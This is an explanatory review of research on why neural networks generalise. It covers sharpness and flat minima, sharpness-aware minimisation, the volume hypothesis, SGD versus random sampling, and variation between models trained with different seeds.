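Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, argued that flat solutions should generalise better because they take less information to describe. At a flat minimum, small errors in the weights raise the loss only slightly, so the weights can be recorded with low precision. A weight between 0 and 1 takes about 3 bits to record to the nearest tenth and about 10 bits to the nearest thousandth. A network that needs fewer bits is simpler, and simpler networks should overfit less.

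One experiment tested a training method that searches for flat minima on 200 noisy examples. In ten runs, its error rate on new data was at most 0.25 percentage points above the lowest possible, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ordinary training. However, the ordinarily trained networks went on to fit outliers in the training data, so the two methods were not compared at equal training loss.

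Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived the idea by comparing batch sizes in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with the Adam optimiser until the loss stopped improving, using either 256 examples or 10% of the training set per batch. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. Each cell of the table gives the small-batch result and then the large-batch result. TIMIT is a set of speech recordings.

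| Network and data | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 30 / 259 |
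| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 13 / 422 |

The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate on new data in every case. But a larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argues that this explains the gap in accuracy. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can eliminate the gap. Sharpness might then be a side effect of whatever made the large-batch networks less accurate.

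### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic problem, which is that rescaling a ReLU network changes its sharpness but not its function. The linear network with weights w₁ and w₂ shows how large the change can be. Suppose its loss is

(w₁w₂ − 1)²

At any minimum, the largest curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both solutions compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily high, provided the curvature isn't zero in every direction.

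Rescaling also changes other measures of flatness. One is the sum of the curvatures, which determines how much the loss rises on average after a small random change to the weights. Another is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. If flatness instead means the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum, every minimum is infinitely flat.

The objection shows that good solutions can be sharp, but not that SGD finds them or that flat solutions can be bad. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), which is too sharp. Mulayoff and colleagues avoid the problem by using the flattest set of weights for each function. Their bound rules out functions with overly strong kinks because even the flattest weights for those functions are too sharp for training to settle there.

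Another reply is to measure sharpness so that rescaling cannot affect it. Adaptive sharpness, introduced by Kwon and colleagues in 2021, allows each weight to change in proportion to its size. Adding 0.01 to both weights raises the loss to 0.0004 when starting from the solution (1, 1), but to 0.01 when starting from (10, 0.1). Increasing both weights by 1% raises the loss to 0.0004 from either solution.

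### When sharpness fails to predict generalisation

Removing the effect of rescaling does not make sharpness a good predictor of generalisation. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compared adaptive sharpness with test error in several large collections of models, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

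Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Nearly all had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The sharper versions tended to do better on sketches and other unusual images. The researchers suggest this is because high learning rates in fine-tuning lead to flatter solutions but also damage the robust features that CLIP learned in pretraining.

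The closest test to an equal-loss comparison used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. All had similar accuracy on ordinary test examples, but their error on one set of unusual examples ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same image distortions, flatter ones generalised better, but this relationship did not hold across ResNets trained with different distortions. Among the transformers, it was inconsistent even when the distortions were the same. In both kinds of network, sharpness correlated mostly with the learning rate. Sharpness may therefore seem to predict generalisation well in experiments where higher learning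 rates improve it, and badly where they harm it.

They argue that no sharpness measure can predict generalisation for all data, using a linear model with each weight written as a product uᵢvᵢ. For a suitable scaling and simplified data, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the weights' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The weights (0, 2.5) are therefore flatter than (1, 2) by the first measure and sharper by the second. Which measure predicts generalisation depends on whether the true rule is sparse. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure unaffected by rescaling and likewise notes that such measures can differ in how well they predict generalisation.

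Sometimes a good solution has to be sharp. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that a tighter boundary between two classes can increase sharpness even when the model generalises perfectly. In their larger experiments, weight decay and other regularisers often led to sharper solutions, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness.

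### Flat solutions that generalise badly

Despite this evidence, a weaker claim could still be true, that the flattest solutions always generalise well even though some sharp ones do too. Wen, Li and Ma tested this claim in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), using inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1, with the product of the first two as the label. They measured sharpness by the sum of the curvatures.

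For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, they proved that every flattest perfect fit generalises well, given slightly more than d training examples. If the hidden layer has biases, one of the flattest solutions memorises the data, using a separate neuron for each training example. If d is 30, the dot product of a training input with itself is 30, and with any other input it is at most 28. A neuron with that training input as its weights and a bias of −29 is active only on that example. On a new input, every neuron is off and the network fails. Another solution is equally flat but correct on every input, so we cannot use sharpness to tell the best solution from the worst.

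Wen and colleagues also ran sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) that lowers the loss and its sharpness together. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. SAM generalised well in the network without biases but badly in the one with them. It also generalised well in a third network, which used a simplified form of layer normalisation (rescaling the hidden layer's outputs to a fixed length), even though some of that network's flattest solutions generalise badly. Something other than sharpness must have led SAM to a good solution there.

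### Language models

In language model pretraining, a flatter solution can have a higher loss on new text. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary AdamW with SAM and two variants. The table gives the results for a model with 23.9 million non-embedding weights.

| Method | Loss on held-out text | Largest curvature | Sum of curvatures |
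|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM had the lowest maximum curvature and the highest loss. Singh and colleagues trace this to the model's confidence. With two possible answers, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a model can become flatter by being more confident, whether or not it is right. In image classifiers, SAM's pressure towards flatness acted about equally through confidence and through how the network's output depends on its weights, but in language models it acted mostly through confidence. Functional-SAM removes the part of this pressure that acts through confidence. Preconditioning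 scales the uphill step for each weight as Adam scales its own steps. With both changes, the method also did slightly better than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, with a loss of 2.61 compared with 2.63.

The evidence for flatness is stronger when developers go on to change the weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance r from a minimum, the original loss rises by about

½ r² × (curvature in the direction of the move)

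Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained a model with 60 million weights using either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned it on computer code. When the two versions reached the same fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 for the AdamW version and 0.1 for the SAM version. SAM checkpoints also forgot less than AdamW checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. Models with equal pretraining loss can therefore differ in how well they keep their abilities during later training.

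The rescaling objection is weaker here, because fine-tuning acts on the weights. Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same change in their weights, as the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) do when 0.01 is added to each weight. Watts and colleagues checked the proposed mechanism and found that the SAM models did have lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. The formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, especially for AdamW models trained on many tokens.

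Ordinary training settings had similar effects. A higher peak learning rate in pretraining reduced forgetting even when it made the original model worse, as expected if larger steps keep sharpness down. Longer pretraining with AdamW made models more fragile, consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025).

Watts and colleagues also applied SAM to the last stage of pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score than the standard version (42.9 against 43.2). But the SAM version lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Watts and colleagues don't know why it lost at least as much performance as the standard version after fine-tuning on music data.

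Less is known about flatness in other kinds of fine-tuning. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had barely examined the link between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, and the paper reports that SAM reduces this effect.

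## Whether the optimiser or the network does the selecting

Explanations based on margins, small norms, gradient noise and flatness all attribute generalisation to the optimiser, but a rival explanation attributes it to the network. Some functions correspond to a far larger volume of weight settings than others. If the functions that generalise fill most of the low-loss region, almost any method of reaching low loss will find one of them, and SGD is just a fast way to search. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed this idea, which they call the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*.

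### Why good solutions might fill more space

If a network with w neurons per layer can produce all the right outputs for a task, a larger network with W neurons per layer can copy it using w neurons in each layer. The connections from the spare neurons to those w must be close to zero, but the connections into the spare neurons can take any value because they don't affect the network's output. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, the copy restricts about 10,000 of the million weights between two layers. A function that needs every neuron restricts all million, so it fills a much smaller share of the space of possible weights.

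Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use this count to prove a theorem about choosing uniformly at random among all the weights that fit the training data. A random setting of the weights is a copy of the small network with probability roughly exp(−C), where C is proportional to wWD times a logarithm that depends on how precise the restricted weights have to be, and D is the number of layers. A random setting that gives wrong outputs on a share Δ of new inputs fits n training examples with probability (1 − Δ)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−Δn). For an error rate of 10% and 1,000 examples, (1 − Δ)ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Fits with error rate Δ are therefore rarer than copies of the small network once Δ exceeds C/n, so a typical fit has an error rate of about C/n or less.

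For the network above with ten layers, wWD is 100,000, so the theorem's bound is useless without well over 100,000 examples, though the network has about 10 million weights. The bound also gets worse as the network gets wider, so it can't explain why extra width often helps. Nobody could carry out the random selection the theorem describes for a large network, and the theorem doesn't show whether SGD's solutions resemble random ones.

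### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by removing the optimiser. Their guess-and-check method sets every weight to a random value between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, because larger ones take too many guesses. Labelling 32 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

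LeNet can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions exist. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on test images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang, Ni and colleagues explain in the talk *Loss landscape is all you need* that SGD would do much better if the networks weren't matched for loss, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

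Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match depended on an unusual choice of starting weights. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks with each method. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss almost vanishes once every label is right, and SGD practically stops. From a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Changing the scale made no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change its predicted labels.

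The 96.3% figure comes from a comparison at unequal losses, because SGD continues to lower the loss after fitting the labels, while guess and check stops there. But Peleg and Hein also examined SGD after a single epoch, when its losses, adjusted for the scale of the weights, were similar to those of the guessed networks. At the same loss, SGD still had higher average test accuracy. When they started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the data, test accuracy improved in almost every case. On these tiny training sets, SGD therefore finds solutions that generalise better than a typical network that fits the data.

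Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth to separate the two causes. Extra width improved SGD's solutions but generally not the guessed ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth made the guessed solutions worse, and made SGD's either worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

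Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated what guess and check would find with larger training sets. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weights and estimates how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. The walk becomes less likely to return to combinations it has visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones, such as those with perfect training accuracy. To make this feasible, they used small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy in per cent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. Both training methods used Adam.

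| Data and number of training images | Typical random fit | Full-batch training | Minibatch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of training over random fits generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and colleagues, who used more data and found that typical low-loss solutions often generalised as well as SGD's. The trend also fits the theorem, in which good copies outnumber bad fits only when there are many examples.

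The trend is less clear when measured by errors, however. On MNIST, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The accuracy gap on MNIST may have narrowed partly because both accuracies were approaching 100%. Full-batch training also beat minibatch training in every row of the table, so minibatch noise can't be the source of the advantage over random fits here.

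When random fits generalise, the parametrisation seems to be responsible. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' results replicate with squared loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

### SGD and Bayesian sampling

Guess and check is a form of Bayesian inference. The prior is the probability that random weights produce each function. Discarding the functions that don't fit the training data leaves the posterior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether SGD finds each function about as often as its posterior probability predicts.

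In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions. They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. Functions found in both samples made up 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the posterior sample. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Results were broadly similar for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks and for a network that classified film reviews.

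Mingard and colleagues conclude that good generalisation comes mainly from the network's built-in bias and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect. But two classifiers with error rates below 2% will agree on most of 100 test images anyway. Mingard and colleagues also found that they could estimate the probability of a particular set of mistakes by multiplying the error probabilities of the individual images. So the agreement may be mostly because the same images are hard for both methods. Peleg and Hein add that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

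### The local learning coefficient

The volume hypothesis concerns all the good solutions together. One can also ask how much low-loss volume surrounds a single solution, a question that *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) takes up. The local learning coefficient, λ, is one measure of this. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose minima need not be isolated points. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at the solution. As ε approaches zero,

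V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The lower the coefficient, the more slowly the volume shrinks.

If the loss curves upward in all k directions, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so the exponent λ is k/2. Each direction in which the loss stays constant lowers λ by ½. The two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has one such direction, along the curve of minima, so λ is ½ at every minimum. Sharpness differs fiftyfold between the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but λ is the same because rescaling changes only the constant of proportionality c. Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness therefore doesn't apply to λ.

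With n training examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to

exp(−nL) n^(−λ)

where L is the training loss there. If two solutions have equal loss and coefficients of 10 and 12, the first is favoured by a factor of about n², or 100 million with 10,000 examples. A Bayesian sampler will even accept a slightly higher loss in exchange for a lower coefficient. Researchers have extended this reasoning to policies in reinforcement learning.

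SGD need not favour the same solutions. It follows a path from one starting point and may never reach a large low-loss region elsewhere. Its noise also varies across weight space. In Chen and colleagues' example of stochastic collapse, strong noise traps a weight at a loss of 0.25 even though zero-loss solutions exist. The posterior probability of that point would vanish as the data grew. In the identity task, SGD drifts along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), although λ is the same everywhere on the curve.

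### Bad solutions that SGD can reach

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether SGD's implicit bias is strong enough to overcome a bad starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. After training a network to fit these labels, they used its weights as the starting point for training on the correct labels. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Data augmentation means random crops and flips of the training images. Momentum adds part of each earlier step to the next one.

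| Added to plain SGD | Ordinary random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |

All these networks classified almost every training image correctly, so the 56% solution is a global minimum of training error. Plain SGD reached it by changing the weights very little. The distance from the bad start to the solution was 0.21 times the norm of the final weights, compared with 0.95 from an ordinary start. Once the labels fit, the gradient is tiny and nothing pushes the network towards a simpler solution.

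Weight decay and augmentation both supply such a push. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even when the loss is close to zero. Augmentation alters the training images, and a network that has memorised the originals tends to get the altered ones wrong, so the gradient grows again. Momentum instead enlarges the steps. At 0.9, the setting Liu and colleagues used, it makes steady movement in one direction up to ten times as fast.

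With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4 times the length of the final weights. The starting weights must therefore have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones, so regularisation must have shrunk them by at least that factor. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters much more for good generalisation than researchers had thought. It acts during the search as well as at the end, making good solutions easier to find.

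The experiment shows that SGD's starting point can keep it from sampling solutions in proportion to their volume, and that its own preference for simple solutions can be too weak to undo a bad start. It doesn't measure how much volume the bad solutions fill, because the start was deliberately contrived. From an ordinary random start, plain SGD reached 84.8% without explicit regularisation.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, found that full-batch training could perform about as well as SGD on CIFAR-10 when they added explicit regularisation to replace the implicit effect of the noise. Minibatch noise is therefore not essential, which rules out one version of the optimiser explanation. The result doesn't establish the volume hypothesis, because gradient descent still determined the path and the added regularisation favoured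 some solutions over others.

### Memory of initialisation

Liu and colleagues used artificial starting points, but ordinary random ones can also have lasting effects. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from random weights of 25 sizes, with ten seeds for each. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every size. Test accuracy was 85.0% from the smallest starting weights and 58.6% from the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly narrowed this gap. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, test accuracy varied by only four to five percentage points across the starting sizes.

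This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the volume hypothesis. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of its layers, so enlarging all the starting weights should barely change a random network's predicted labels. Random networks that fit the training data should therefore generalise about equally well whatever the size of the starting weights, but SGD's solutions did not.

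The two-weight network offers a simple model of this memory, because gradient flow never changes w₁² − w₂². Weight decay shrinks this difference, as finite steps do, and Adam's separate scaling of each weight's step also changes it. Das and colleagues propose that the amount of forgetting depends on a sum over all the training steps:

- for plain SGD, the sum of η²/b
- for weight decay of strength κ, the sum of κη
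- for Adam and similar methods, the sum of η

η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The slow SGD runs had a sum of about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why waiting didn't help. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, a sum of 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 percentage points, and a sum of 4.7 reduced it to less than one point. These formulas come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues use them as a guide to the experiments, not as a theorem about ResNets.

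A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation brought the spread to zero and the test accuracy to 94.2%. Das and colleagues infer that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes more from implicit or explicit regularisation during training than from the random network. But networks with equal test accuracy may compute different functions. The experiments also covered only ResNets on CIFAR-10, so it remains an open question how long language models retain such a trace.

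### Training on fresh data

All these experiments used training sets that the network could fit, usually over many passes. Language models train on most of their pretraining data about once. Each minibatch is a new sample from the whole distribution, so SGD follows a noisy gradient of the population loss. The model has no fixed set of examples to memorise, so there is no set of perfect fits among which the noise could select.

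*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared training on limited, repeated data with training on fresh data. It used image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, and varied the batch size. With repeated data, smaller batches often led to a lower final loss on new data. With fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps, though small batches still saved computation because each step required less of it.

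Small batches could give higher loss because noise sends training down a different path, or because it only makes the model wander around the same path. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size of a GPT-2 run from 64 to 512 partway through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used large batches from the start. If the noisy run had entered a different region, a larger batch probably would not have brought it back so quickly.

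They also compared the models' predictions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible answers. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. After the increase in batch size, the model's distance from a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different seeds. So a period of noisy training had no noticeable effect on the function beyond the usual variation between seeds.

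This matters for language models because many results about SGD noise concern which perfect fit it leads to, and those results may have little bearing on pretraining. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset, so noise could matter more there. Different seeds still gave different predictions in the experiments, so the runs didn't all learn the same function. The experiments also measured an average over ordinary test data, which could hide differences on rare or off-distribution inputs. They varied the noise but not the kind of optimiser. Weight decay sometimes improved results even on fresh data, so other parts of training can still affect the outcome.

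### Where the predictions differ

Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the size of the starting weights, while keeping the network, the data and the final loss the same, should change the kinds of function that training finds if the optimiser does the selecting, but not if volume does. The low-learning-rate experiments favour the optimiser, although they matched training accuracy rather than loss. Under the standard recipe the difference in accuracy disappeared, which is consistent with either explanation.

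The volume hypothesis predicts that a typical network sampled at random from those that fit the training data will generalise about as well as a trained network once there are enough data. The optimiser explanation predicts a lasting gap. The gap is large with 30 images and smaller with 600, but those results come from small networks with two-valued weights and don't show whether it would close completely.

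The explanations also suggest different remedies for a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. If classifiers that rely on grass fill most of the low-loss volume, a new seed or optimiser will rarely help, and developers will need to change the data or the architecture. If the optimiser is responsible, a different one might find a classifier that relies on the animal's shape, even with the same network and photographs.

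## How models with equal loss differ on new inputs

Testing whether a new seed or optimiser changes what a model has learned requires many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, and a second test on which the rules they might have learned give different answers. Language tasks are useful for this because a model can often guess the right answer from the words in a sentence without using their order.

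### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

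On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, at rejecting four kinds of invalid inference. Guessing would give 50%.

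| Invalid inference | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Making the noun in a phrase like "behind the manager" the object | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Reading a passive sentence as active | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Treating a clause after "unless" as true | 14 | 41 | 70 |

Every model accepted at least 93% of the valid inferences that reused the first sentence's words, so the models that did well on swaps weren't simply rejecting everything. Still, no seed produced a model that had fully learned the difference between subject and object. All 100 models also misread passives, so a new seed would not have fixed that error.

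The experiment compared models with matching accuracy, which is a looser condition than equal loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally favourable local minima, so small random differences determine which one training reaches. As remedies, they propose models with stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

### Stress tests in other fields

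If the training data reward a shortcut, as in the skin-lesion example, models that differ only in their seed should fail in much the same way, but if several solutions fit the data equally well, the failures should vary between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues used this difference to test for underspecification. They trained many copies of a model, checked that the copies performed nearly equally on ordinary tests, and then compared them on harder ones.

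The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
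| ImageNet, changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy between copies was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones. On ObjectNet, the spread was small, but two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because models that make more errors can differ on more images.

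D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and got 100 models with accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how much each model relied on gender when the pronoun might refer to someone's profession. The correlation between this reliance and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. This correlation had almost no relationship with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model could do the task well without a strong stereotype. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike, so changing only the fine-tuning seed can't show all the ways the models might differ.

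Across 100 models fine-tuned on MNLI, accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% and was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on HANS (rank correlation 0.07).

The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable confidence estimates on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one. However, only 287 images came from the new camera. Copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied in accuracy on most skin types by about as much as chance would produce. They varied more on one darker skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

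### Clusters of strategies

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether models that use different rules also lie in different parts of the loss surface. They measured the MNLI validation loss along straight lines between pairs of the models that McCoy and colleagues had published. The loss rose little or not at all between two models that did well on the word-overlap part of HANS, or between two that did badly, but it rose between a model that did well and one that did badly.

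The loss often dips along the line between two fine-tuned models, so comparing it only with the loss at the ends can miss a barrier. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. It never exceeds the loss at the ends, but it rises by 0.2 between the second and fourth points before falling again. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap. When they grouped models with small gaps between them, they found two clusters.

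Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar and did better when the subject and object were swapped. But they were also more likely to treat a sentence as implying every clause it contains, as in the "unless" example.

Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap test much better than sharpness did. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters among models trained to recognise paraphrased questions. During training, some models near the boundary between the clusters moved into the one that generalised better, while models near the middle of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Longer training would therefore not have corrected most of the models in the cluster that generalised worse.

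The two MNLI clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary validation performance, so the comparison isn't at exactly equal loss. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that one could relate the clusters to ordinary performance instead of behaviour on unusual sentences.

### Why average accuracy hardly varies

Other evidence suggests that differences between seeds are mostly harmless. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. To test whether some runs were better overall, Jordan split the test images into two halves. Runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the second half, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

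The errors behaved like separate coin tosses. About 36.2% of the networks classified one particular test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. When errors on n test images are independent, the variance of test accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ (1 − εᵢ)

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy over the whole distribution of images has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between runs.

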